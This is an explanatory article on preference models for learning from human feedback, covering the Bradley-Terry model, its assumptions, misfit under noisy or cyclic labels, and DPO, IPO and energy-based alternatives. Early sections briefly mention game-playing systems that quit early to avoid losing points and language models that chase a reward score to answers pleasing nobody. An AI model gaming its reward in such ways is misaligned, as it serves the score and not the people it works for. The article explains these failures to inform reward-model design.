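# Preference models for learning from human feedback: noise, rankings, cycles and disagreement beyond the logistic pairwise model

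## How comparisons between answers become a quality score

A preference model gives the probability that a person offered several options will pick a particular one. Statisticians and psychologists have used such models for about a century to rank players from match results and to measure judgements that have no natural unit. In the last decade, developers of language models (programs that write text in reply to a prompt) have started using them too. They collect large numbers of human choices between answers, fit a preference model to the choices, and use the fitted scores to steer the language model towards answers that people like. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Most of it relies on the Bradley-Terry model, named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952.

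Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides the method into three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Second, they ask annotators, who are people or, increasingly, other models, which of two answers is better, and train a reward model on those choices. This model takes one prompt and one answer and returns a single number, the answer's score. Third, they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher.

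### Why compare and not grade

Much of what people want from an answer can't be defined in a way that a computer could check. Hand-written definitions of success also tend to fail when a system is optimized to meet them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) cites game-playing systems that quit a game early to avoid losing points. People could demonstrate the right behaviour instead, but someone has to be able to produce it, and a system that learns by imitation struggles to do better than the people it imitates. Judging answers is easier, since most people can tell a good explanation from a bad one even if they couldn't write the good one.

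Developers ask people to compare answers rather than mark them out of ten because one person's seven is another person's five. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, describe a public website where visitors vote between answers from two anonymous language models. The researchers chose voting because they saw no way to hold a large crowd to one grading rubric. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, report that people found comparisons easier to give than numerical scores "in some domains", and that the comparisons were just as useful for learning what people wanted.

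A simple choice between two answers omits the strength of the preference and the reason for it. An annotator who finds A slightly clearer and an annotator who finds B dangerous both choose A. Some interfaces record the strength, for instance on an eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but Lambert notes that developers have reduced even these ratings to a simple choice before training. The choice is also relative, so an annotator can prefer one answer when both are wrong.

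### The Bradley-Terry model

Take three answers to the same prompt, A, B and C, with scores r(A) = 2, r(B) = 1 and r(C) = 0. The Bradley-Terry model turns scores into probabilities of choice:

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

The sigmoid, or logistic function, σ is an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and maps 0 to one half. A leads B by one point, so annotators choose A over B with probability σ(1) = 0.73. A leads C by two points, so they choose A over C with probability σ(2) = 0.88. The exponential of an answer's score can be read as its strength, which is 7.39 for A, 2.72 for B and 1 for C. A's chance against B is its share of their combined strength, 7.39 out of 10.11. Each extra point of score gap multiplies the odds of choosing the higher-scoring answer by 2.72.

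The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Changing the three answers' scores to 102, 101 and 100 would leave every probability the same, so a score of 2 means nothing by itself. Analysts choose the zero point by convention. Chiang and colleagues set one player's score to zero, and Christiano and colleagues rescale their learned rewards to have an average of zero. With reward models, one could add a different constant to the scores for each prompt without changing any predicted choice between answers to the same prompt, and those are nearly always the only answers annotators compare. Such labels therefore don't establish that an answer scoring 2 on a cooking question is as good as one scoring 2 on a legal question.

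### Fitting the scores

The score comes from a neural network. Developers usually start from a language model and attach a small extra layer, which converts the model's internal state at the end of the answer into one number. Training then adjusts the network to make the observed choices as probable as possible. For each comparison it reduces this loss:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

With the scores above, the label "A over C" gives a loss of −log 0.88 = 0.13, while the less likely label, "C over A", gives −log 0.12 = 2.13. The difference between the two losses equals the score gap, so a larger gap means a larger loss when the lower-scored answer is preferred.

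Each label changes the scores in proportion to one minus the probability that the model gave to the observed choice. When A scores 2 higher than C, the model gives A a 0.88 probability of being chosen, so a label for A widens the gap with a weight of 0.12 and a label for C narrows it with a weight of 0.88. One unexpected label therefore undoes about seven expected ones. If 88 in 100 annotators choose A, these effects cancel and the gap stays at 2, so the loss fits how often annotators choose A as well as which answer most of them prefer.

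Annotators often favour the answer with the lower true score, even when the logistic model is exactly right. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) considers a case where one language model writes both answers, the true scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and annotators choose by the logistic rule. Only about 67% of the labels then favour the better answer. If the standard deviation is about 3.2 instead, the figure rises to 84%. Most of the errors occur on pairs with similar true scores.

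### What developers do with the score

Best-of-n selection is the simpler use. The language model generates n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. If the candidates are A, B and C, the user sees A. This process doesn't change the language model.

Reinforcement learning changes the language model, by generating answers, scoring them, and shifting probability towards the ones that score well. The reward model is only a stand-in for what people want, though, and a language model that chases the score too hard will find answers that score well and please nobody. The usual objective therefore charges for moving away from the starting model:

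maximise: average score − λ × KL(new model ‖ starting model).

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and λ sets how heavily the objective penalizes that difference. Lambert shows that the best new model produces each answer with a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(score / λ). Suppose the starting model writes A, B and C equally often and λ is 1. The ideal trained model then writes A 67% of the time, B 24% and C 9%. It still writes the weaker answers sometimes, and the score gaps determine how often.

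### Where the model came from

In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed that the value a person perceives in an option varies from moment to moment along a bell curve, and that the person picks whichever option seems most valuable at the time. Two years later the mathematician Ernst Zermelo wrote down what is now called the Bradley-Terry formula, with a "playing strength" for each competitor in a tournament. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) credits Zermelo with the model and Bradley and Terry with its later formal treatment. In 1959 R. Duncan Luce derived the same rule from the axiom that the relative chance of choosing one option over another should not depend on what else is available. Thurstone's model also gives this rule if one replaces his bell curve with the Gumbel distribution, which is slightly lopsided.

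Another argument for the Bradley-Terry model is that it assumes the least beyond each competitor's average record. Many tables of pairwise probabilities would give the same average records, and the Bradley-Terry table has the greatest entropy among them. Fang and colleagues compare its role to that of the bell curve in ordinary statistics, as the starting point. *AutoEval Done Right* (2024) lists the World Chess Federation and the European Go Federation among the model's users.

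Preference learning entered reinforcement learning in 2011, when two groups independently proposed inferring a system's objective from qualitative feedback such as pairwise preferences. Christiano and colleagues applied the idea to deep neural networks in 2017. Their contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the better one, typically in three to five seconds. A network learned a reward for each moment, and the sum over a clip was its score in the Bradley-Terry formula. The system learned most of the tasks from between half an hour and five hours of human time, with feedback on less than 1% of what it did. Christiano and colleagues compared the learned reward to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives one player's chance of beating the other. Later researchers applied the method to summaries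 and then to general instructions.

### Players who meet thousands of times, and answers that meet once

Chatbot Arena closely resembles chess, with each language model as a player that has one score. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models reply, and the visitor votes. By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes on more than 50 models, or roughly 8,000 votes per model. Sun and colleagues use a larger count of 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, an average of over 26,000 matches per model, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) puts the later total above 3 million. In theory, scoring N players from random pairings takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons. For 130 players that is several hundred, give or take a constant factor, and the arena has thousands of times as many. Each score summarises a long record of matches, so nothing needs to be predicted.

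In reward modelling, the players are single answers, and each typically meets one opponent, once. A hundred thousand answers therefore yield fifty thousand comparisons, while N log N would be above a million. We can't estimate a separate score for each answer from these comparisons, for two reasons. First, an answer with one win and no losses has no finite best score, because a larger gap between it and its opponent always fits the result better. Second, if A has met only B, and D has met only E, no chain of comparisons connects A to D, so there is no overall ranking to recover.

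The network makes the problem solvable because it computes the score from the text, which lets comparisons inform one another. If annotators favour worked steps in thousands of pairs, a new answer with worked steps scores higher before it has been compared with any other answer. By 1973 statisticians had a linear version, which predicts strength from measured characteristics. But because a reward model's score is predicted from features rather than recorded from results, any feature that tends to accompany winning can raise it, whether or not that feature makes the answer better. Length is a well-known example.

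Sun and colleagues prove that the approach can work in principle. If the Bradley-Terry model holds and the true score varies smoothly with the numerical representation of the text, the network's score gaps approach the true ones as comparisons accumulate. In practice the guarantee is weak, because convergence slows as the representation gains dimensions, and language models use thousands. The guarantee is also weaker for pairs with very different scores, where the sigmoid is nearly flat and a small change in predicted probability means a large change in the score gap. Moving the probability from 0.731 to 0.736 changes the gap by about 0.025, but moving it from 0.993 to 0.998 changes it by more than a full point. In theory, it is therefore better to compare answers with fairly close scores, but these are also the pairs that annotators most often get wrong.

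### What the formula takes for granted

Sun and colleagues also describe assumptions under which the formula is exactly true. Every answer has a fixed score. Each annotator adds a private bias to each answer's score and always picks the answer with the higher total. Across annotators, the differences between these biases follow a logistic distribution. The same formula results if everyone agrees on the scores and the randomness comes from the act of judging. With one label per pair, the data can't distinguish a real difference of opinion from a slip of attention.

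In plain words, the model rests on these assumptions:

- One number holds everything about an answer that affects the choice.
- The same curve converts score gaps into probabilities for every pair, prompt and annotator.
- The annotator always picks a winner and never calls a tie.
- The odds between two answers stay the same whatever other answers are on offer.
- Preferences never run in a circle, with A over B, B over C and C over A.
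- All annotators apply one shared standard, and their differences are noise around it.

The logistic model allows only certain combinations of pairwise probabilities. Three answers, A, B and C, have three pairwise probabilities, but the model determines all of them from two score gaps, A to B and B to C. If A beats B with probability 0.73 and B beats C with probability 0.73, A must beat C with probability 0.88, and an observed 0.75 or 0.97 would count against the model. With ten answers, nine gaps determine all 45 pairwise probabilities.

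### Order, probability, strength and quality

How much a false assumption matters depends on what the scores are used for. A preference model can rank answers correctly, predict how likely people are to choose one answer over another, measure how strongly they prefer it, or track how good the answers really are. A model that does one of these well may still fail at the others.

Ranking the answers in the right order is the least demanding requirement for a reward model. If the true scores are 2, 1 and 0, a model that gives 4, 2 and 0 has the order right, and so does one that gives 2, 1.9 and 0. This is enough for best-of-n selection, which only picks the highest-scoring answer. Sun and colleagues call this property order consistency and argue that it should be the main aim of reward modelling, since changing the scores without changing their order leaves the same answer on top.

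That argument holds for selection but not for reinforcement learning with a penalty. If the scores in the solution given earlier are 2, 1.9 and 0, with λ still at 1, the ideal trained model writes B 44% of the time instead of 24%, even though the order of the answers is unchanged. Doubling λ cancels a uniform stretch, such as 4, 2 and 0, but no value of λ corrects an uneven distortion such as 2, 1.9 and 0.

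Predicting how often annotators prefer each answer is a stricter target than predicting which answer they usually prefer. With scores of 4 for A and 2 for B, the model predicts that A beats B 88% of the time. If annotators choose A only 73% of the time, the model has the right winner but is poorly calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities don't match the observed frequencies.

Even a perfectly calibrated model would not show how strongly people prefer one answer to another. If two copies of an answer differ only by a spelling mistake, nearly everyone will choose the clean copy, so the fitted score gap will be huge, though hardly anyone cares much. Annotators may split evenly between two thoughtful answers to a moral question, giving a gap near zero, even though each of them feels strongly. The gap reflects how reliably people choose one answer over the other, but reinforcement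 learning uses it as a measure of how much they care.

Treating the scores as measures of quality requires a further assumption. Order consistency refers to the true order of the answers, and inferring that order from labels assumes that annotators are right at least half the time at every score gap. Lambert lists several reasons they may not be: they may favor long answers, certain formatting, or answers that agree with them. If most annotators prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, a model that predicts their choices perfectly will score the wrong answer higher, and more comparisons from the same annotators will not reveal the mistake. Finding it requires evidence from outside the comparisons, such as an answer key, a program's test results, or a review by an expert with time to check.

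## What the logistic model learns when its assumptions are false

Training a Bradley-Terry model produces scores even when no set of scores could reproduce people's choices. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) work out what those scores mean when the model is wrong. They start from the comparisons and do not assume that answers have true scores.

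### The closest fit

Let p be the real probability that annotators choose A over B, and q the probability the model predicts. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the average training loss equals

constant + average over comparisons of [p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))].

The term in brackets is the KL divergence between the real and predicted probabilities of a choice, which is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. The constant reflects the unpredictability of the choices themselves, which no model can reduce. Training therefore finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to the real choice probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often annotators compared it. If some Bradley-Terry model gets every probability right, training will find it, given enough comparisons and a flexible enough network.

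This measure of closeness penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence. If the real probability is 0.90, predicting 0.99 adds 0.144 to the loss and predicting 0.81 adds 0.031, though both are off by 0.09.

Pukdee and colleagues checked the result on 16 artificial items. They built one set of choice probabilities that obeys the Bradley-Terry model and another that violates it but whose closest Bradley-Terry fit is the first set. Then they trained reward models on up to 131,072 comparisons from each. The learned scores moved towards the same target in both cases. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell to 2.8 percentage points for the first set and 6.6 for the second. More data cannot remove all of the second error, because no Bradley-Terry model can match those probabilities exactly.

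The weighting matters when developers train on one kind of comparison and use the scores on another. Pukdee and colleagues also trained four simple reward models, each on 10,000 comparisons from a different public dataset, and tested them all on general instruction-following questions from one of those datasets, UltraFeedback. The model trained on UltraFeedback ordered 82% of the test pairs correctly. Two models trained mainly on safety comparisons ordered 74% and 75% correctly. Another reward model supplied the test labels, so these figures measure agreement with that model, not with people.

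### Two worked examples

Suppose annotators compare each pair among A, B and C equally often, and the model can give each answer any score. The slope of a pair's loss with respect to its score gap is q − p, where q is the predicted probability of a win and p is the actual one. At the best fit, the slopes from A's comparisons sum to zero, so A's total predicted wins equal its total actual wins. The same holds for B and C. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) derives a matching condition for a method that trains a language model directly on comparisons.

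In the first example, A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 90% of the time. Annotators would produce this pattern if they always recognized the better answer but accidentally chose the wrong one 10% of the time, however large the difference in quality. No Bradley-Terry model can reproduce it. If A beats B and B beats C at odds of 9 to 1, the model requires A to beat C at 81 to 1, or 98.8% of the time. The best fit gives A, B and C scores of 1.63, 0 and −1.63. It underestimates how often A beats B and B beats C, and overestimates how often A beats C, but it ranks the three answers correctly.

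The model's compromise depends on how often annotators compare each pair. If they compared A with C ten times as often as either of the other pairs, the model would predict 0.76 for A over B, 0.76 for B over C and 0.91 for A over C. The fitted probability for A over B would drop by eight percentage points even though nobody's preferences had changed.

In the second example, A beats B 51% of the time, A beats C 51% of the time, and B beats C 99% of the time. Perhaps A contains a joke that slightly more than half of annotators love and the rest hate, while B and C are plain answers and C has a mistake. A beats both B and C more often than not, but the best fit ranks B first, with scores of 0.69 for B, 0 for A and −0.78 for C.

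| Choice | First example: real | First example: fitted | Second example: real | Second example: fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| B over C | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| A over C | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.69 |

B comes first because the fit ranks answers by their average win rate, also known as the Borda count. B wins 74% of its comparisons, A 51% and C 25%. The fit ranks answers this way whenever annotators compare all pairs equally often, because a higher score means a higher predicted average win rate, and the predicted averages have to equal the real ones. The average win rates also determine the scores when preferences form a cycle.

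Someone choosing one answer for a mixed audience might reasonably put B first, since it nearly matches A head to head and almost never loses to C. But B overtakes A because of its record against C, which has nothing to do with how A compares with B. If we remove C, the fit puts A ahead by 0.04. A also comes first, narrowly, if we keep C but compare it with B only once for every 50 comparisons of each other pair. So the order of the two best answers can depend on which weak answers the dataset contains and how often they appear.

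### When the fit is exact

Pukdee and colleagues also give a condition under which the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right. It holds if, for any given prompt, the winning answer and the losing answer come from independent draws, one from a source of winners and one from a source of losers. The score is then

r(answer) = log [probability under the source of winners / probability under the source of losers].

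Suppose a strong language model writes A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, and a weak one writes A 20%, B 30% and C 50%. A developer pairs one answer from each and labels the strong model's answer the winner, without anyone reading either. The strong model writes A while the weak one writes B in 18% of pairs, and the reverse happens in 6%, so A wins 75% of the pairs that contain both A and B. The formula gives A a score of log(0.6/0.2) = 1.10, B a score of log(0.3/0.3) = 0 and C a score of log(0.1/0.5) = −1.61. The scores for A and B reproduce the 75% win rate, since σ(1.10 − 0) = 0.75.

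Pukdee and colleagues mention this recipe, with a "good" and a "bad" generator, as a way to guarantee that the model fits. The guarantee holds, but the reward model learns to tell the two generators apart. If the strong model opens with a certain stock phrase ten times as often as the weak one, and the phrase is unrelated to the rest of the answer, the phrase adds log 10 ≈ 2.3 to the score whether or not readers care about it. An error that both generators make equally often adds nothing. Even if B were confidently false, it would still outscore C. A perfect fit to such data shows that the labels were consistent, but it doesn't show that better answers get higher scores.

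Independence between winners and losers is sufficient for the logistic model to fit exactly, but not necessary. Usually one language model writes both answers and an annotator picks the winner, so winners and losers are generally not independent, yet the choices may still follow the logistic rule perfectly. Pukdee and colleagues prove a weaker converse. If the choices fit a Bradley-Terry model, some independent pair of sources would give the same choice probabilities, though the actual data may have been produced differently. They suggest treating strong dependence as a warning, for example when someone makes the winner by editing the loser, but under their theorem dependence doesn't rule out an exact fit.

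### Is the right order enough?

The first worked example gets every probability wrong and the order right. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, use their standard of order consistency to argue that developers could do without the logistic form. The argument has these steps:

1. Developers use a reward model to find good answers, and don't need it to forecast votes.
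2. A learned score that preserves the true order is the true score passed through some increasing function, so optimizing either one gives the same result.
3. Annotators pick the truly better answer at least half the time, and more often when the true scores are further apart.
4. A model that agrees with the labels often enough must therefore agree with the true order on most pairs.
5. Any method that predicts the labels well will do, whether or not it uses score gaps and a sigmoid.

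As an alternative, they split each comparison into two examples, one answer marked "won" and the other marked "lost". An ordinary classifier learns to predict whether an answer won from that answer alone, and the log odds of its prediction serve as the score. This again ranks answers by average win rate, so in the second worked example the classifier would also put B first. On data from a good and a bad generator, it would learn the same log ratio as the Bradley-Terry model.

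The proof behind step 4 requires very clean labels. Even with the most favourable choice of its constants, it guarantees agreement with the true order on 75% of pairs only if the model matches at least 99.6% of the labels. No model can match that many labels when annotators make mistakes on a quarter of the pairs. A simpler argument assumes only that annotators are right more than half the time on every pair. The true order then agrees with more labels than any other order does, so a method that maximized agreement would find it with enough data.

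But the order learned with the logistic loss may not be the one that matches the most labels. In the second worked example, suppose the true order is A, B, C. A majority of annotators is right on each pair, and this order matches 67.0% of the labels, compared with 66.3% for B, A, C. Training still puts B first. The example violates the second half of step 3, since annotators are less reliable on A against C than on B against C, even though A and C are further apart. When that condition fails, the Bradley-Terry model can get the order wrong even with unlimited data and a correct majority on every pair.

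Step 2 holds for best-of-n selection, but reinforcement learning with a penalty also depends on the size of the gaps between scores. In the earlier example with scores of 2, 1 and 0, doubling the scores while λ stays at 1 changes the trained model's shares of A, B and C from 67%, 24% and 9% to 87%, 12% and 2%. The classifier would also widen the gaps. If annotators follow the logistic rule with the original scores and compare each pair equally often, the classifier's log odds are 1.42, 0 and −1.42, which give shares of 77%, 19% and 4%.

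Tuning λ can't correct for a stretching of the reward scale that varies between prompts, because the same λ applies to all of them. If the reward model exaggerates gaps on factual questions and shrinks them on questions of taste, the trained model will change too much on the first and too little on the second, even if the reward model ranks the responses to every prompt correctly. Sun and colleagues evaluated their reward models only by best-of-n selection, across more than 12,000 runs, so their experiments don't test the argument in this case, where it is weakest.

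### Labels that never conflict

An answer with one win and no losses has no finite best score, and any pair on which all annotators agree has no finite best gap between its two scores. The loss for such a pair is 0.13 at a gap of 2, 0.007 at a gap of 5 and 0.00005 at a gap of 10, and it keeps falling as the gap grows.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) show in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* how this affects the language model. At the penalized optimum, the odds of writing A instead of B are the starting odds times exp(score gap / λ). When the labels are unanimous, the gap grows without limit and the probability of B goes to zero for every value of λ, so the penalty no longer keeps the trained model near its starting point.

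Small samples make unanimity common. Suppose 80% of people would choose A over B, but the dataset has only one label for the pair, as is typical. A single label is always unanimous, and this one favours B with probability 0.2. If we fitted each such pair separately, the best fit would rule out the better answer one time in five.

Near-unanimous preferences also make other predictions unstable. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) gives a case in which two models trained on the same data learn slightly different probabilities. Both predict that B beats C 98% of the time, but one predicts that A beats C 98.01% of the time and the other 99.99%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the first model then predicts that A beats B 50% of the time and the second 99.5%. The two-point difference behind this gap is hard to estimate because the data contain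 hardly any cases in which A loses to C.

Ordinary reward models partly avoid this because they don't fit the labels perfectly. The network has to score many similar answers, some of which won and some lost, and developers also limit how closely it fits the labels, for example by stopping training early. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that this underfitting is crucial to RLHF because it keeps the gaps finite and lets the penalty work.

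Direct preference optimization, or DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, removes that protection by training the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* (2024) sets out the derivation. Write π for the trained model's probability of an answer and π₀ for the starting model's. The formula for the penalized optimum can be solved for the score:

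r(answer) = λ log [π(answer) / π₀(answer)] + a term that depends only on the prompt.

The last term cancels when we subtract the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Substituting the rest into the Bradley-Terry loss gives

loss = −log σ(λ log [π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)] − λ log [π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)]).

DPO is thus a Bradley-Terry fit in which the language model supplies the scores, so the closest-fit result and the problem with unanimous labels both apply to it. According to *Aligning Transformers with Continuous Feedback via Energy Rank Alignment* (2024), with one comparison per prompt, the optimum gives the winner a probability of 1 and the loser 0. Accuracy tests won't detect this. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) defines a measure of accuracy that uses only the sign of the score gap, so a gap of 50 counts the same as a gap of 0.5.

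### A limit on the gap

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trace the problem to the log odds. Raising an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 73% adds one point of score gap, and so does raising it from 99% to 99.6%. Their alternative, identity preference optimization or IPO, uses the probability itself:

maximise: average probability of beating an answer from a fixed source − λ × KL(new model ‖ starting model).

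An answer's reward is now its average win rate, which lies between 0 and 1, so unanimous labels can't push it to infinity. To avoid training a separate model of win rates, they derive a loss for individual comparisons, which *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) sets beside DPO's:

loss = (gap − 1/(2λ))², where gap = log [π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)] − log [π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)].

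Each label pulls the gap towards a fixed target. Suppose there are only two answers, A and B, which the starting model writes equally often, and λ is 1. If annotators always choose A, the gap settles at 0.5 and the trained model writes A 62% of the time. If they choose A 80% of the time, the labels for B pull in the opposite direction, so the gap settles at 0.3 and the model writes A 57% of the time. With plenty of labels, a model trained with DPO would write A 100% of the time in the first case and 80% in the second.

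The limit applies even when everyone rejects B because it is dangerous, so a model trained by IPO with λ at 1 still writes B 38% of the time. Setting λ to 0.1 cuts that to under 1%, but also loosens the penalty on every other prompt. IPO also still ranks answers by average win rate. In the second worked example, with each answer equally common in the fixed source, it ranks B above A, as the logistic fit does. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues support IPO with mathematical proofs and some small artificial choice problems, where it did better than DPO.

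Papers disagree about how much IPO constrains the model. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) says that the squared loss keeps the ratios between answers' probabilities close to those of the starting model. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects that the loss controls only the ratio within each pair. Suppose C is also possible but annotators only compare A with B. Shares of 62%, 38% and 0% for A, B and C minimize the loss, and so do 6.2%, 3.8% and 90%, because the ratio of A to B is the same. The loss therefore doesn't prevent the model from mostly writing C, which no one has judged.

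### Answers that nobody compared

Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) make the same kind of objection to DPO in *Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model*. DPO is meant to reach the optimum of the penalized objective, which requires its implicit scores to equal the true scores plus a constant for each prompt. Minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss guarantees this only if the loss has a single best solution. If even one possible answer never appears in a comparison, its score can take any value without changing the loss, so there are many best solutions, only one of which is right. Since a prompt has infinitely many possible answers, Hong and colleagues conclude that DPO can't be relied on to find the right solution.

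Their proposal is an energy-based model, a type of model that gives every possible item a probability proportional to the exponential of a score. They apply it to the chance that people would prefer one answer to all others:

P(answer is best) = exp(r(answer)) / sum of exp(r) over every possible answer.

Every answer appears in the sum, so changing any score relative to the others changes the probabilities. Hong and colleagues prove that this model has exactly one best fit, and that it has the required scores. Nobody can compute an infinite sum, so their training loss, energy preference alignment (EPA), compares the chosen answer with the rejected one and with answers to unrelated prompts:

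loss = −log [exp(r(chosen)) / (exp(r(chosen)) + exp(r(rejected)) + sum of exp(r) over the unrelated answers)].

Without the unrelated answers, the EPA loss is the same as the DPO loss. Suppose the chosen answer scores 2, the rejected one 1, and two unrelated answers also score 1. The DPO loss is 0.31 and the EPA loss is 0.74. If the unrelated answers fall to −3, the DPO loss stays at 0.31, while the EPA loss drops to 0.32. EPA therefore trains the model to give low scores to unrelated answers. In an initial experiment, Hong and colleagues found that after DPO training, answers to other prompts scored only slightly lower than the rejected answers, although almost anyone would consider them much worse. They also report that EPA did better than DPO on public benchmarks.

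The uniqueness argument is right about finite datasets, which leave out nearly everything a model could write. But *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* proves that DPO has a single optimum if every answer has some chance of entering a comparison, and Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove the same for IPO when the comparisons cover everything the starting model can write. A language model usually gives some probability to any text, so this coverage can hold in principle, but any real dataset falls far short of it. In practice, the network scores answers missing from the data by their resemblance to those it has seen. In a summary for non-specialists, Hong and colleagues accept that the Bradley-Terry model works adequately for training ordinary reward models, and direct their criticism at DPO.

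Hong and colleagues' guarantee requires answers that people prefer to every alternative, but a pairwise label shows only that an annotator chose A over B. They treat the chosen answer as a good approximation because only finitely many answers could be better and almost any random string of text would be worse. This is a reasonable basis for ranking irrelevant text lower, but it helps much less in choosing between two competent answers that no annotator has compared.

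## How errors in human judgement are modelled

Using the logistic curve means assuming that annotators guess when two answers are about equally good and almost never make a mistake when one is much better. If they err in some other way, fitting the curve gives some labels too much weight and others too little.

### Adding a disturbance to each score

A random utility model, such as Thurstone's, explains errors by adding a random disturbance, e, to each answer's score. The annotator chooses A over B when

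r(A) + e(A) > r(B) + e(B), which is the same as e(B) − e(A) < r(A) − r(B).

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1, and in one judgement the disturbances are −0.4 for A and 0.9 for B. The totals are 1.6 and 1.9, so the annotator picks B. The probability of choosing A is the probability that B's disturbance minus A's is smaller than A's score minus B's. The curve that turns this score gap into a probability is the link function, and its shape depends only on how the disturbances are distributed.

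The logistic curve comes from the Gumbel distribution, in which a disturbance falls below x with probability exp(−exp(−x)). If A's disturbance is x, then B loses whenever its own disturbance is below x + gap, which has probability exp(−exp(−x − gap)). Averaging over all values of x, and writing t for exp(−x), gives

P(A over B) = ∫ exp(−t) × exp(−t × exp(−gap)) dt = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap)) = σ(gap),

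where t runs from zero to infinity. Thurstone's model uses Gaussian disturbances instead. The difference between two independent Gaussian disturbances is also Gaussian, so if that difference has a standard deviation of 1,

P(A over B) = Φ(gap),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z.

Sun and colleagues explain why drawing a separate logistic error for each pair of answers fails. The error on A against C has to equal the error on A against B plus the error on B against C, but the sum of two independent logistic errors isn't logistic. Attaching a Gumbel disturbance to each answer avoids this contradiction. It also determines the choice probabilities when annotators choose among three or more answers, where the choice of distribution matters more.

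### Two curves that are hard to tell apart

The units of the score are arbitrary, so a fair comparison of the two curves requires rescaling one to match the other. The normal curve is within one percentage point of the logistic curve at every gap if the gap is divided by 1.70 before applying Φ.

| Score gap | Logistic | Gaussian, rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 72.2% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 88.0% |
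| 3 | 95.3% | 96.1% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 99.8% |

Even if we knew the gap was exactly 1, we would need nearly 9,000 labels on that one pair for the difference between 73.1% and 72.2% to reach two standard errors. Preference datasets typically have one label per pair, and the gaps are unknown. We can pool information across pairs, but a flexible network can also absorb much of the difference by adjusting the scores. Sun and colleagues say the logistic curve is popular because it is mathematically convenient and fits the data better.

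The two models predict ordinary choices almost equally well, but they differ more when an annotator picks an option with a much lower score. If A leads B by 10 points and an annotator picks B, the label adds 10 to the logistic loss and about 20 to the rescaled Gaussian loss, because Gaussian disturbances are hardly ever large enough to overturn such a lead. A single wrong label on an easy pair therefore has more influence on the scores in Thurstone's Gaussian model.

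Other assumptions give quite different curves. The statistician Hal Stern proposed a family of models in which two competitors collect points at random and the first to reach a set number wins. Requiring more points makes the curve steeper. Suppose A and B collect points at rates of 7.39 and 2.72, the exponentials of their scores. If the first point decides the match, A wins 73% of the time, exactly as under Bradley-Terry. If the winner is the first to reach five points, A wins about 93% of the time.

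### Learning the curve from the data

A modeller who doesn't want to choose a curve in advance can estimate it from the data. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (Yamasaki, 2026) starts with the logistic curve and alternates between two steps. The first fits the scores using the current curve. The second holds the scores fixed, sorts the pairs by score gap, and uses isotonic regression to find the best-fitting curve that never falls as the gap rises. If the observed win rates at gaps of 1, 2 and 3 are 0.70, 0.65 and 0.90, the first two are in the wrong order, so the method replaces both with their average, 0.675, and leaves the third unchanged.

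Yamasaki tested this on artificial tournaments with 25 to 400 players, using a true curve with much heavier tails than the logistic. On that curve, a player with a lead of 10 still loses about 3% of the time. The learned curve improved the ranking of the players in most settings. It improved the predicted win probabilities most clearly when there was very little data, or when there were many players or matches. With very little data, the gain probably came from restraining an overfitted Bradley-Terry model and had little to do with the true shape of the curve. With many players or matches, the method seems to have corrected the curve itself. One update of the curve was usually enough, and repeating the two steps too often led to overfitting.

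Results on sports data were similar. In English football and American baseball, with 20 and 30 teams, the learned curve predicted win probabilities better only when a small share of the pairings was available for training. It helped over a wider range of training shares in professional tennis, where 457 players had met in only 2,522 of more than 104,000 possible pairings. Rankings again improved in most cases, partly because a flat stretch in the learned curve allows two players to be tied when there is too little data to rank one above the other. The curve can also reach 0 or 1 exactly, which makes the usual logarithmic loss infinite if a result given probability 0 occurs. Yamasaki's main experiments therefore used squared error.

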